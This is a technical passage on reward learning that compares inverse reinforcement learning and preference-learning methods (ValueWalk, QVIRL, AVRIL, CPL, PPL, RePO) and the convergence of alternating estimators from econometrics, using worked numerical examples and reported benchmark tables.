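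The same approach works in larger problems if the reward is a weighted sum of $K$ known features. The learner first solves $K + 1$ systems of linear equations, one for each feature and one for the hidden reasons. It can then test any weights by substituting them into a formula. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) brought this method from economics into machine learning. *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* notes that these estimators still solve a fixed-point equation, though a simpler one than Rust's.

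This method needs enough observations of every state that matters. It couldn't have used the original fork data, which contained no choices inside the room. If the data had only five visits to the room, all ending at the good door, the learner would estimate the probability of choosing that door as 100%, the gain from hidden reasons as 0, and $x$ as 2. Errors in the observed frequencies cause errors in the estimated reward, so the estimates are less precise than those from Rust's algorithm. In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced this problem by using the estimated reward to recalculate the choice probabilities and then estimating the reward again. If repeating these steps converges, it gives the same answer as Rust's algorithm with less planning.

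Choice frequencies also can't determine the level of the rewards, because they reveal only differences between values, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes in describing Hotz and Miller's result. Economists often assume they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state to get around this. In the fork, the anchors were stopping, worth 1, and the worthless door, worth 0. If these were really worth 2 and 1, the same choices would mean the good door is worth 2.85. A learner that assumed the wrong anchor values would fit the observed behaviour perfectly but get the reward wrong. Rawat and Rust warn that its predictions for a changed environment may also be wrong.

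### Reusing a fixed set of policies

For comparisons of segments, Knox and colleagues needed both $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for every reward function their learner tried. They approximated these values by re-evaluating known policies under each reward function, which takes much less computation than finding the best policy.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ of a policy are the total amounts of each feature that it can expect to collect, with later amounts discounted if necessary. They don't depend on the weights, so the learner calculates them once. The value of the policy under any reward function is then

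$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = w \cdot \psi^\pi(s,a).$$

In the delivery game, for example, a policy might cross seven squares of ordinary road and two of brick, pass one coin and then reach the destination. Its total reward is $-7 - 4 + 1 + 50 = 40$. If the reward for each brick square were $-5$ instead of $-2$, the learner could recompute the total as 34 without planning again.

The learner prepares a set of policies in advance. For each new reward function, it approximates $Q^*$ and $V^*$ with the highest values that any of these policies achieves. Neither approximation can be too high, since no policy does better than an optimal one.

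The error in the advantage, which is the difference between the two, can still go in either direction. Suppose $x = 2$ at the fork, and the set contains a single policy that stops at the fork and would open the worthless door if it ever reached the room. The approximate values are 1 for stopping, 0 for going on and 1 for the fork itself. The approximate advantages are therefore 0 for stopping and −1 for going on, while the true ones are −1 and 0. The approximation is too high for stopping and too low for going on, so it ranks the wrong action first. If the policy still stops at the fork but would open the good door, going on has an approximate value of 2 and the fork a value of 1, so the approximate advantage of going on is +1. A true optimal advantage is never positive, and the proof that the regret model is identifiable relies on this.

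A good approximation therefore depends on a varied set of policies. Knox and colleagues drew feature weights at random from nine numbers between −50 and 50, used planning to find a policy for each resulting reward function, and kept every policy with new successor features. They stopped after 300 draws in a row added no new policy. In the delivery task, this produced 70 reward functions. They also removed any policy that was optimal for the true reward, because a real learner would be unlikely to start with one.

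The approximation worked well in Knox and colleagues' small grids. With 30 comparisons from artificial raters who followed the model that the learner assumed, the regret learner found a near-optimal policy in 83 of 100 grids and the partial-return learner in 73. With 300 comparisons, they succeeded in 97 and 86 grids. But training was slower with regret than with partial return, and the loss repeatedly fell and then spiked, so the researchers kept the reward function with the lowest loss instead of the final one. The delivery task has only six features, and nobody knows in general which policies to prepare for a more complex task. Knox and colleagues suggest occasionally planning with the current reward estimate and adding the resulting policy to the set.

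### Searching over values instead of rewards

Finding optimal values from rewards is hard, but finding rewards from optimal values is easy. Rearranging the optimality equation gives

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

The learner can therefore guess the values first and calculate the reward they imply. At the fork, it might guess that going on is worth 2, the good door 2 and the worthless door 0. The equation then gives a reward of $2 - 2 = 0$ for the step itself, which agrees with what the learner knows. If it guesses 3 for going on and leaves the doors unchanged, the step would need a reward of 1, so the learner rejects the guess. In general, the learner uses the values to calculate the likelihood of the observed actions, and the prior to assess how plausible the implied rewards are.

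ValueWalk (Bajgar et al., 2024) performs the random walk over action values in this way. It also corrects for the fact that equal ranges of values can correspond to unequal ranges of rewards, although leaving out this correction made little practical difference. Because each step is a short calculation with no planning loop, the learner can also compute which direction makes the values more probable. It can then take long steps that it will probably accept, instead of small random ones.

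The equation averages over possible next states, so the learner needs a model of the environment. If it has only records of behaviour, it can use the observed next state instead, but it then treats that state as the only possible one. Bajgar and colleagues call this a crude approximation.

A random walk is still slow when a neural network represents the values. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution to fit the posterior as closely as possible. The method, QVIRL, uses Gaussian distributions to represent uncertainty about the optimal values. A neural network outputs an average and a spread for each action value, and how strongly the errors in different values are correlated. These correlations are essential because the learner can infer from the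 choices at the fork that going on is worth one point more than stopping, but not how much either is worth, so if its estimate of one is too high, its estimate of the other probably is too.

QVIRL gains speed by making two approximations. The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so QVIRL takes the maximum over actions two at a time and replaces each result with a Gaussian that has the same average and spread. It also uses an approximate formula for the probability of each action, averaged over the uncertain values. The learned distribution is reliable only where training data exists, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding behaviour from states that the demonstrator didn't visit.

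### One value function for many rewards

Chan and van der Schaar's earlier method, AVRIL, uses variational inference to train two neural networks together. One gives a mean and a spread for the reward at each step. The other represents a single Q-function that predicts the demonstrator's actions. The training objective penalises the networks when the reward implied by the Q-function, $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$, is improbable under the reward distribution, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The method needs only recordings of what the demonstrator did, without a planning loop or access to the environment.

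Chan and van der Schaar admit that the idea is "theoretically suspect". Each Q-function corresponds to one reward function, so a single Q-function can't represent a distribution over reward functions.

This makes AVRIL too confident. After 73 choices out of 100, any $x$ between about 1.6 and 2.4 fits the fork data reasonably well, and each has its own action values. A correct posterior must include all of them. AVRIL fits a single Q-function, with $x$ near 2, and centres the rewards on what it implies, so the reward posterior omits the uncertainty about which Q-function is right. The spread that remains depends heavily on $\lambda$. In Chan and van der Schaar's objective, repeating every demonstration ten times multiplies every term by ten, so the best-fitting spread stays the same, whereas a correct posterior would narrow.

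### Testing the estimates

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) compared the three methods on 100 random eight-by-eight grids. Each learner received only five demonstrations of five steps each, from an artificial demonstrator with $\beta = 2$. They checked how often the true reward of a state fell inside the learner's 90% interval, which should happen about 90% of the time. They also scored the policy that did best on average under the learned rewards, on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and optimal behaviour gets 100.

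| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 |

QVIRL came close to ValueWalk, which served as the reference because it samples from the true posterior. AVRIL's intervals missed almost half of the true rewards, and its policy was worse than random, even though its $\lambda$ was chosen on separate grids to bring it closest to ValueWalk. When $\lambda$ was too small, the distribution stayed close to the prior, and when $\lambda$ was too large, it shrank towards a single reward function. A cautious policy, which maximised the average over the worst 10% of cases, raised AVRIL's score to 37.

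The false confidence also made it harder to collect useful data. In a test on random grids, each learner could request up to 30 more demonstrations and choose their starting points by estimating where it would learn most. QVIRL improved almost as much as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests.

QVIRL can also learn directly from images, which earlier Bayesian methods had not done. With 20 demonstrations each of the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, it scored 19.7 and 701. IQ-Learn, a strong method that learns one Q-function without measuring uncertainty, scored 20.0 and 740, and the differences could be due to chance. These games are too large to calculate the true posterior, so although QVIRL imitates well, its uncertainty estimates could not be checked against that posterior. In both the grids and the Atari games, the demonstrators were programs that followed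 the Boltzmann model. The results therefore show how well a learner can estimate values when its feedback model is correct, but real people may not follow that model.

In their 2024 experiments, Bajgar and colleagues measured how much time a learner saves by searching over values. They compared ValueWalk with Ramachandran and Amir's method on three grids. They also tested a version of the older method that plans at every step but uses ValueWalk's more efficient way of choosing steps. The table gives the seconds each method needed to produce one effectively independent sample from the posterior.

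| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramachandran and Amir | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| Same, with better steps | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

In the largest grid, better steps made the older method about 13 times faster, and searching over values gave a further 24-fold speedup. On the smallest grid, where the researchers compared the samples, ValueWalk and the original method agreed on the rewards, so the speedup didn't come from a less accurate answer.

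That grid also showed why a distribution can be more useful than a single best estimate. The demonstrator headed for a goal worth 10 and avoided a square worth −30. ValueWalk's distribution for the goal's reward included both positive and slightly negative values, since someone might also go there to escape unpleasant squares. AVRIL's distributions were much narrower, and they made the true rewards of both the goal and the dangerous square extremely unlikely. AVRIL also did not rate the dangerous square as worse than most others, because no demonstration had entered it. A version of AVRIL with a model of the environment corrected this second fault.

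ValueWalk is still slow on larger tasks. On three standard control problems, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, it took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL took one to five minutes. Both came close to the demonstrator's performance with 15 demonstrations, though ValueWalk needed fewer. AVRIL can therefore imitate behaviour well even though its reward estimates are unreliable.

Chan and van der Schaar designed AVRIL mainly for medicine, where a learner can't experiment on patients. They trained it on intensive-care records to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator or give antibiotics, and it matched held-out decisions slightly more accurately than the alternatives. A new policy trained only on AVRIL's reward did almost as well, which suggests that the reward reflected some of the doctors' aims. The reward for ventilating an otherwise average intensive-care patient also rose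 as blood oxygen fell below the average. But the records contain no true reward to compare with, so these checks couldn't have revealed the overconfidence that later appeared in the grids.

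## Can the unknown values be removed from the likelihood?

The methods so far all estimate optimal values, by planning, reusing old policies or guessing the values directly. Other researchers have rewritten the feedback model so that no values appear in it. Their methods search for a policy that explains the feedback, without training a reward or value function.

### Replacing advantages with a policy

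The rewriting relies on a slightly different idea of optimal behaviour. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an agent earns a bonus for being unpredictable. At each step it receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

and it maximises the expected total. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so an unlikely action earns a large bonus, and $\alpha$ sets the size of all the bonuses. The optimal policy therefore spreads its choices over several actions while favouring the better ones. As in Rust's model, with $\alpha$ in place of $1/\beta$, its choices follow the Boltzmann formula and the value of a state is the soft maximum. Rust used these formulas to describe the person under observation, but here they describe the ideal behaviour against which a rater measures regret. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula, $\sum_{a'}\exp(Q^*(s,a')/\alpha)$,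 equals $\exp(V^*(s)/\alpha)$, so the probability of an action is $\exp([Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)]/\alpha)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

Suppose the good door is worth 2 and $\alpha = 1$. The room is worth $\log(e^2 + e^0) = 2.13$, so at the fork, going on is worth 2.13 and stopping is worth 1. The optimal policy goes on 75.5% of the time, and the value of the fork is 2.41. The advantage of going on is $2.13 - 2.41 = -0.28$, which is the logarithm of 0.755. The advantage of stopping is $-1.41$, the logarithm of 0.245. Without the bonus, these advantages would be 0 and −1.

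Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, substitute this identity into the regret model:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\alpha\beta\Big[\sum_{\sigma_1} \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{\sigma_2} \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]\Big).$$

The formula now contains only the optimal policy. The CPL method trains a neural network to represent this policy by making the observed comparisons as probable as possible. This makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected segments. The full version also discounts later steps and sets $\beta = 1$.

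### Why the probabilities must add up to one

The constant-shift problem would return if a learner instead trained a network to output an unrestricted advantage for every action. A policy avoids the problem because its probabilities must add up to one. Adding 5 to both log-probabilities at the fork would multiply each probability by about 148, which would break that constraint.

This restriction also guarantees that the implied advantages belong to some reward function, because any policy $\pi$ is optimal for the reward $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$. With the bonus, an agent following another policy $\pi'$ receives $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - \alpha \log \pi'(a \mid s)$ at each step. On average this is $-\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi'$ from $\pi$. The KL divergence measures the difference between two distributions and is zero if they match and positive otherwise,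 so no policy can score above zero and only $\pi$ scores zero everywhere. Every state therefore has a value of zero, and the advantages equal the rewards.

The guarantee holds for any policy, even an untrained one, so it doesn't show that the learner has found what the rater wants. But Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited comparisons if raters follow the regret model exactly. Under those conditions, the fitted and optimal policies must give every pair of segments the same difference in score. Because the action probabilities in each state add up to one, summing over every possible last action removes that action from the equation. Repeating this shortens the segments to single actions, and the two policies must agree on each of them.

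### Related methods

Three other methods use similar substitutions. IQ-Learn, the imitation method used as a baseline for QVIRL, learns a single Q-function from demonstrations and calculates both the policy and the reward from it. Inverse preference learning (Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh, 2023) puts the reward implied by a Q-function into the partial-return model, so it needs no separate reward network. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used way to train language models, treats a whole reply as one action. Nothing follows the reply, so its advantage is $r - V^*$, and $V^*$ cancels in a comparison of two replies to the same prompt. The regret and partial-return models are then equivalent, and Hejna and colleagues derive DPO as a special case of CPL. DPO replaces the bonus for unpredictability with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model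 before this stage of training, so the identity becomes $A^* = \alpha \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) uses this form for longer control tasks and adds labels that mark each segment as safe or unsafe.

### What the learner still has to know

CPL saves much computation because the learner no longer has to solve a planning problem for each guess. But the designer still has to choose $\alpha$, and can't infer it from comparisons within a single state. Suppose a rater at the fork prefers going on over stopping 73% of the time, so the log-odds are 1. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, CPL learns a policy that goes on 73% of the time. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 instead, the log-probabilities of the two actions must differ by 10 to explain the same answers, so CPL learns a policy that goes on 99.995% of the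 time.

The entropy bonus also changes what the model predicts about raters. Suppose one clip shows a good move in a position with ten equally good moves, and another shows the only sensible move in a different position. Neither agent made a mistake, so the original regret model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. With the bonus, the ideal policy makes the move in the first clip only a tenth of the time, so that move's advantage is $\alpha\log 0.1$, while the only sensible move has an advantage of about 0. At $\alpha = 1$, the model predicts that raters will prefer the second clip 91% of the time. A smaller $\alpha$ weakens this effect, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ the prediction is 56%. The delivery study doesn't support this effect of the bonus, because its regret scores contained no entropy bonus.

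Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that the learner must also know how the rater discounts the future. The learner also needs comparisons that cover the available actions. In their example, a state has three actions, but raters compare only two of them and split evenly. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these answers perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly takes the action that nobody has judged. If the raters always prefer one of the two actions they compare, the best fit gives the other a probability of zero, which implies an advantage of negative infinity.

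To fix this, they multiply the score of the rejected segment by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Raising the probabilities of both segments then improves the fit, so the learner favours actions that appear in the data. In the example, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, it prefers the policy that ignores the third action. This is cautious, but the third action might be the best one. The adjustment also departs from the regret model, because it gives the two possible answers a probability of 41% each, and these no longer add up to 100%.

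The values return if someone wants the reward itself, for example to train a robot in another building. Combining the identity with the equation for $Q^*$ gives

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s) + V^*(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')].$$

The learner has the policy but not $V^*$, and it needs the transition probabilities to average over the next state. Even with those probabilities, it can't determine the true rewards. Cho and colleagues prove that the same policy stays optimal if any function of the state, $h(s)$, replaces $V^*(s)$ in this formula. Setting $h$ to zero at the fork gives a reward of −0.28 for going on and −1.41 for stopping, instead of the true 0 and 1. Both sets of rewards produce the same behaviour as long as the room is there. If a builder bricks up the room, so that going on ends the episode, stopping is better under the true rewards, but going on is still better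 under the reconstructed ones.

### The behaviour policy as a new input

The optimal advantage of an action is defined by assuming that optimal behaviour follows it. Cho and colleagues object that recordings usually come from imperfect policies. Their method, policy-labeled preference learning (PPL), uses the score $Q^\pi - V^*$ described earlier, so each segment needs a label identifying the behaviour policy $\pi$ that produced it.

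To keep values out of the likelihood, Cho and colleagues also express $Q^\pi$ through policies. The derivation starts with an agent that follows $\pi$ for one step and acts optimally afterwards. Since $Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s) + \alpha\log\pi^*(a \mid s)$, its expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q^*(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a \mid s)\big] = V^*(s) - \alpha\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

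One step of imperfect behaviour therefore costs $\alpha$ times the KL divergence between the two policies in that state. An agent that keeps following $\pi$ pays this cost in every state it reaches. If $D^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of these divergences after the action, then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) - V^*(s) = \alpha\big[\log\pi^*(a \mid s) - D^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

The unknown function $h$ cancels out. CPL keeps the first term in the bracket and drops the second. Dropping it is correct only if the behaviour after each action is optimal.

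The agent in the earlier example always goes on and then opens the worthless door. With $\alpha = 1$, the ideal policy opens that door 12% of the time, so the divergence in the room is $\log(1/0.12)$, or about 2.13. Going on therefore scores $-0.28 - 2.13 = -2.41$, and stopping scores −1.41. CPL ranks going on above stopping, while PPL reverses the order, as in the earlier comparison without the bonus.

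Cho and colleagues want to avoid an error they call likelihood mismatch. In their example, state $s_2$ looks better than $s_1$ in recordings of a poor policy, with a score of 10, while $s_1$ looks better in recordings of the optimal policy, with a score of 20. A learner that is told which policy produced each recording can explain the conflict, because only a competent agent can exploit $s_1$. Without those labels, the learner assumes that one optimal policy produced all the recordings, so it has to attribute the conflict to chance. If the poor policy gets nothing from $s_1$ and produced nine tenths of the recordings, the average score for $s_1$ is only 2, and the learner may wrongly conclude that an optimal agent should choose $s_2$.

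It is unclear whether PPL describes raters better. In the dog-training experiment, people changed their ratings according to the dog's record, but they had watched the dog for two rounds. A rater who sees one short clip may not know which policy produced it, so the policy label can give the learner information that didn't affect the rating. If raters judge each move by what a competent agent could do next, the optimal advantage is the right score and PPL is misspecified.

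PPL's score also counts some mistakes more than once. If the clip shows the agent going on and then opening the worthless door, the optimal advantages add up to $-0.28 - 2.13 = -2.41$. The PPL scores add up to $-2.41 - 2.13 = -4.54$, because the score for going on already includes the expected loss at the door. In a long segment, a late mistake can lower the scores of many earlier steps.

The version that Cho and colleagues train limits this effect. Calculating $D^\pi$ exactly would require running the behaviour policy from every step of every segment, so they instead average over a fixed number of the recorded steps that follow. If the behaviour policy is unknown, they assume it always takes the recorded actions.

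### Tests on simulated robots

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. They recorded policies that succeeded about half the time and cut the recordings into 64-step segments. Artificial raters compared the segments by regret, which the researchers estimated from a policy trained to succeed every time.

The main baseline, P-IQL, learns a reward function from the comparisons under the partial-return model and then trains a policy on it. When trained on the robot's state with one comparison for every two segments, CPL did better than P-IQL on five of the six tasks. When trained on images, the two methods performed about equally with one comparison for every two segments, and CPL did better on four tasks with comparisons between all the segments. Training on images took 10.2 hours and 2.1 million parameters for CPL,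 compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million for P-IQL.

These results can't show that people judge by regret, because the researchers built regret into the artificial raters. They also don't show that assuming partial return does much harm. With these raters, P-IQL's learned reward approximates the optimal advantage, and Hejna and colleagues prove that using the exact optimal advantage as the reward gives the same optimal policy as the true reward.

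A smaller test used real people's answers about simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 comparisons for the "expert" data sets and 500 for the "replay" ones. The table gives each policy's score on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. Preference Transformer is another method that learns a reward first.

| Data set | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
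| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL did best on one data set and worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest the poor result arose because a single person labelled that data by following rules planned in advance, which may not match regret. This is plausible, but the test can't confirm it. The researchers also first trained a separate model to predict the answers and used its predictions to label many more pairs, so CPL didn't learn from the answers directly.

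Cho and colleagues used the same six robot tasks and produced artificial ratings in a similar way. They made one kind of data set from policies that succeeded half the time, and another by adding recordings of policies that succeeded 20% of the time. "Dense" data has comparisons between all segments, and "sparse" data has one comparison per segment. The table averages the reported success rates over the six tasks. Supervised fine-tuning imitates the preferred segments.

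| Data | Supervised fine-tuning | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success level, dense | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| One success level, sparse | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Mixed success levels, dense | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Mixed success levels, sparse | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

PPL had the best average on every kind of data, and CPL did worse than plain imitation. The need for policy labels explains only part of this, because PPL already led CPL by 17 to 21 points when all the recordings came from policies with the same success rate, compared with 23 to 26 points on the mixed data. On the original CPL data, PPL had no clear lead. It averaged 65% on the dense set and 63% on the sparse one, against 64% and 62% for CPL when Cho and colleagues reran it. Their own data also differed in keeping the part of each recording after the robot had succeeded, which the CPL researchers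 had cut, and they warn that their artificial ratings may be noisier.

Cho and colleagues ran a better test of the labels by removing them, replacing the true behaviour policy with one assumed to always take the recorded actions. PPL became only slightly worse on data with one success level but much worse on the mixed data, so knowing the policy helps when the recordings vary in quality.

But this still doesn't make PPL a better model of raters. As in the CPL experiments, the artificial ratings came from a successful policy's estimates of action values. The simulated rater therefore judged actions by something close to the optimal advantage, as CPL assumes. Yet PPL produced better policies, so a method can improve performance without modeling more accurately how feedback arises.

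### Regret in language models

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adapts PPL to language models. Its method, regret-based preference optimization (RePO), treats each piece of a reply as an action and the text so far as the state. It measures departures from a reference model, so the score becomes

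$$Q^\mu - V^* = \alpha\Big[\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - D^\mu\Big],$$

where $\mu$ is the model that wrote the reply. The first term is the one DPO uses. The second penalises later departures from optimal writing, which RePO estimates from the rest of the same reply.

The original argument for including the behaviour policy is weaker for text generation. Adding a word has only one possible result, so a learner can't mistake a poor policy for chance in the environment. The paper acknowledges this and relies instead on its argument that raters look ahead and imagine alternatives.

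Its experiments don't test that idea on people. For the general helpfulness tests, four language models answered 16,000 prompts, and a fifth, GPT-5-mini, scored the replies. The learner trained on pairs made from the highest-scoring reply and one of the others. For the mathematics tests, a correct solution always counted as preferred to an incorrect one. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Other language models judged its replies on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, while the GSM8K and MATH scores are the percentage of problems solved. KTO is a baseline inspired by research on how people weigh gains and losses.

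| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.9 | 23.4 | 77.3 | 53.4 |
| KTO | 34.7 | 30.4 | 79.7 | 54.4 |
| RePO | 36.6 | 27.1 | 80.5 | 54.5 |
| RePO without policy labels | 35.0 | 26.6 | 80.7 | 54.8 |

RePO did better than DPO on all four tests, but its advantage over KTO was small or absent. The larger model, Qwen3-4B, solved 67.4% of the MATH problems when trained with KTO and 65.5% when trained with RePO. When the researchers sampled answers with five random seeds, KTO's average on MATH was higher than RePO's for both models.

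The training settings also favoured RePO in the mathematics tests, because the researchers tuned them only for RePO and its variant, which ended up with a learning rate ten times the baselines'. The size of the gain over DPO is uncertain because the paper reports two MATH scores for DPO on the larger model, 56.7% and 63.7%.

The variant without policy labels also raises doubt about the explanation. It assumes that the model that wrote the reply would always have written the same words, so the variant's score contains no information about that model's real probabilities. Yet it solved slightly more GSM8K and MATH problems than full RePO on both models. The paper concludes that the approximation works well, but much of the benefit may come from the extra term itself, which rewards the learner for making the later parts of preferred replies more likely, regardless of which model wrote them.

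One experiment addressed a supposed human tendency to judge unfinished reasoning harshly. The researchers cut the endings off correct solutions and added pairs that marked the complete version as preferred. On the smaller model, this raised DPO's GSM8K score by 5.2 points but changed RePO's by only 0.2. They infer that RePO already contains the tendency. The result shows that RePO gains little from such pairs, but no person judged the shortened solutions. To test the feedback model itself, researchers would have to compare its predictions with new human answers, as Knox and colleagues did in the delivery study.

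## What happens when the estimate, or the feedback itself, depends on what has already been learned?

Reward learning can be circular in three ways, some more harmful than others. First, reward and value define each other. Second, a learner may combine a new reward estimate with values computed from an old one. Third, when a person rates a machine while it learns, its behaviour can change how the person rates it.

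### Two quantities that define each other

At the fork, the learner infers $x$ from the value of the room, which itself depends on $x$. These two dependencies form a pair of equations. If $\gamma$ is below 1, or if the task always ends, as the fork does, each reward function has exactly one set of optimal values. A learner that solves for these values again with every guess therefore gets the same likelihoods whether it tests $x = 3$ before or after $x = 2$, and the circular dependence only adds computing time.

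The trouble starts when the learner saves time by reusing values from an earlier guess.

### Old values and new rewards

Suppose the learner predicts what the person will do in the room from its own current policy, which follows the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ and so picks the good door with probability $\text{logistic}(x)$. It holds that probability fixed and asks what the door must be worth for the room to be worth 2. The answer is its next estimate:

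$$x \leftarrow \frac{2}{\text{logistic}(x)} = 2\,(1 + \exp(-x)).$$

If it starts from $x = 0$, it opens each door half the time, which gives an estimate of 4 for the good door's value. With $x = 4$ it picks the good door 98% of the time, and the estimate drops to 2.04. The next estimates are 2.26 and 2.21, and they settle near 2.22. The early estimates don't match the behavior used to compute them. For example, a value of 4 explains the data only if the person opens doors at random, but someone who valued the good door at 4 would open it 98% of the time.

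The sequence converges to 2.22 because each round multiplies its difference from that value by about −0.22. But 2.22 is correct only if the person is as error-prone in the room as at the fork. If they always take the better door, the true value is 2, and more rounds won't bring the learner any closer to it. Convergence only shows that the learner's reward estimate is consistent with its own value estimate.

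The same kind of update can also move away from the right answer. Suppose the door is a trap worth −2.4, and the person opens it by mistake 8% of the time. The room is then worth −0.2, and the person goes on at about 23% of their visits to the fork. The update becomes $x \leftarrow -0.2\,(1+\exp(-x))$. The correct value, −2.4, satisfies it, but near that value each round multiplies the error by 2.2. A learner that starts at −2.3 moves to −2.19, −2.00 and −1.67, and ends at about −0.54. One that starts at −2.5 moves to −2.64, −2.99 and −4.19, and falls without limit.

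The estimate of −0.54 fits the fork data just as well, because a mild nuisance that the person meets 37% of the time lowers the expected reward as much as a bad trap that they meet 8% of the time. A learner that tried every value of $x$ would find both explanations, but the alternating learner finds only the mild one or neither.

Something similar happens if both doors' values are unknown and the person always takes the better door. The fork data show that the better door is worth 2, but not which door it is. A learner that starts with a slight preference for the left door credits that door with the whole 2. Its new reward estimate also favours the left door, so the next round gives the same result. The same happens with the right door if the learner starts with a slight preference for that one. Both estimates fit the data perfectly, and neither ever changes. If the learner has picked the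 wrong door and acts on its estimate, it goes on and receives nothing instead of stopping and receiving 1. Running the method from several starting points would reveal the ambiguity, but resolving it would require observations from inside the room.

### When alternation works

Economists have studied these conditions closely because nested pseudo-likelihood, the repeated version of Hotz and Miller's method, alternates between estimating rewards and choice probabilities in this way.

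*Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2002) showed that when one person decides alone, every estimate in the sequence has the same large-sample distribution as the maximum-likelihood estimate. One round is therefore enough with plenty of data, while further rounds improve precision in small samples but take more computing. The guarantee requires a consistent starting estimate of the choice probabilities, meaning one that approaches the truth as data accumulate (Dearing and Blevins, 2019, *Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*).

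The fork helps explain why the method works so well. In Rust's model, people have hidden reasons and make no mistakes, so their choice probabilities are optimal. A small change to an optimal policy hardly changes its value, so a slightly outdated policy gives nearly the right value. If the learner includes the gain from hidden reasons in its update and again starts from 0, its estimates are 2.61, 1.88 and 1.8546, and the third is correct to four decimal places. If the person makes real mistakes, an outdated policy changes the room's value directly, and each round only reduces the error to about a fifth of its previous size.

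Kasahara and Shimotsu (2008), in *Sequential Estimation of Structural Models with a Fixed Point Constraint*, give a general condition for convergence. Close to the solution, one round multiplies the errors in the choice probabilities by a matrix. The eigenvalues of that matrix are the factors by which errors in particular directions grow or shrink, and the method converges if and only if all of them are smaller than 1 in size. In the fork examples, the corresponding factors are −0.22 and 2.2. The condition also assumes, among other things, that every action has some chance of being chosen and that only one setting of the reward parameters can produce the true choice probabilities. The example with two unknown doors violates the second assumption.

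Some learners reduce computation further by only partly solving for the current policy's values. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) does this for populations that contain several unobserved types of people. It updates the reward parameters after only $q$ steps of the inner solver, and proves that the factor governing convergence approaches the ordinary one as $q$ grows.

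Alternation is much less reliable when several parties respond to one another, such as firms deciding whether to enter a market. An error about a rival's behaviour changes the calculated value of entry, even for a firm that responds optimally. In Kasahara and Shimotsu's simulations, the method failed to converge when each firm's presence strongly discouraged the others. They also cite a study of the ready-mix concrete industry in which the estimates kept cycling around several values. Dearing and Blevins found that substantial bias appeared quickly, so stopping after a few rounds may not prevent it.

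One remedy is to move only part of the way towards the new choice probabilities, which prevents overshooting. Dearing and Blevins instead approximate a Newton step, which uses the slope of the equations to estimate where their solution lies. Their method converges even where ordinary alternation moves away from the solution. At the trap, a full Newton step from −2.3 lands on −2.41, close to the true −2.4. However, the step still doesn't show whether −2.4 or −0.54 is the better explanation.

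### Ratings that follow the learner

In all these examples, the data stayed the same while the estimates changed. But when a person trains a machine by praising and scolding it, they produce new data as the machine improves, and those data may depend on how good the machine already is.

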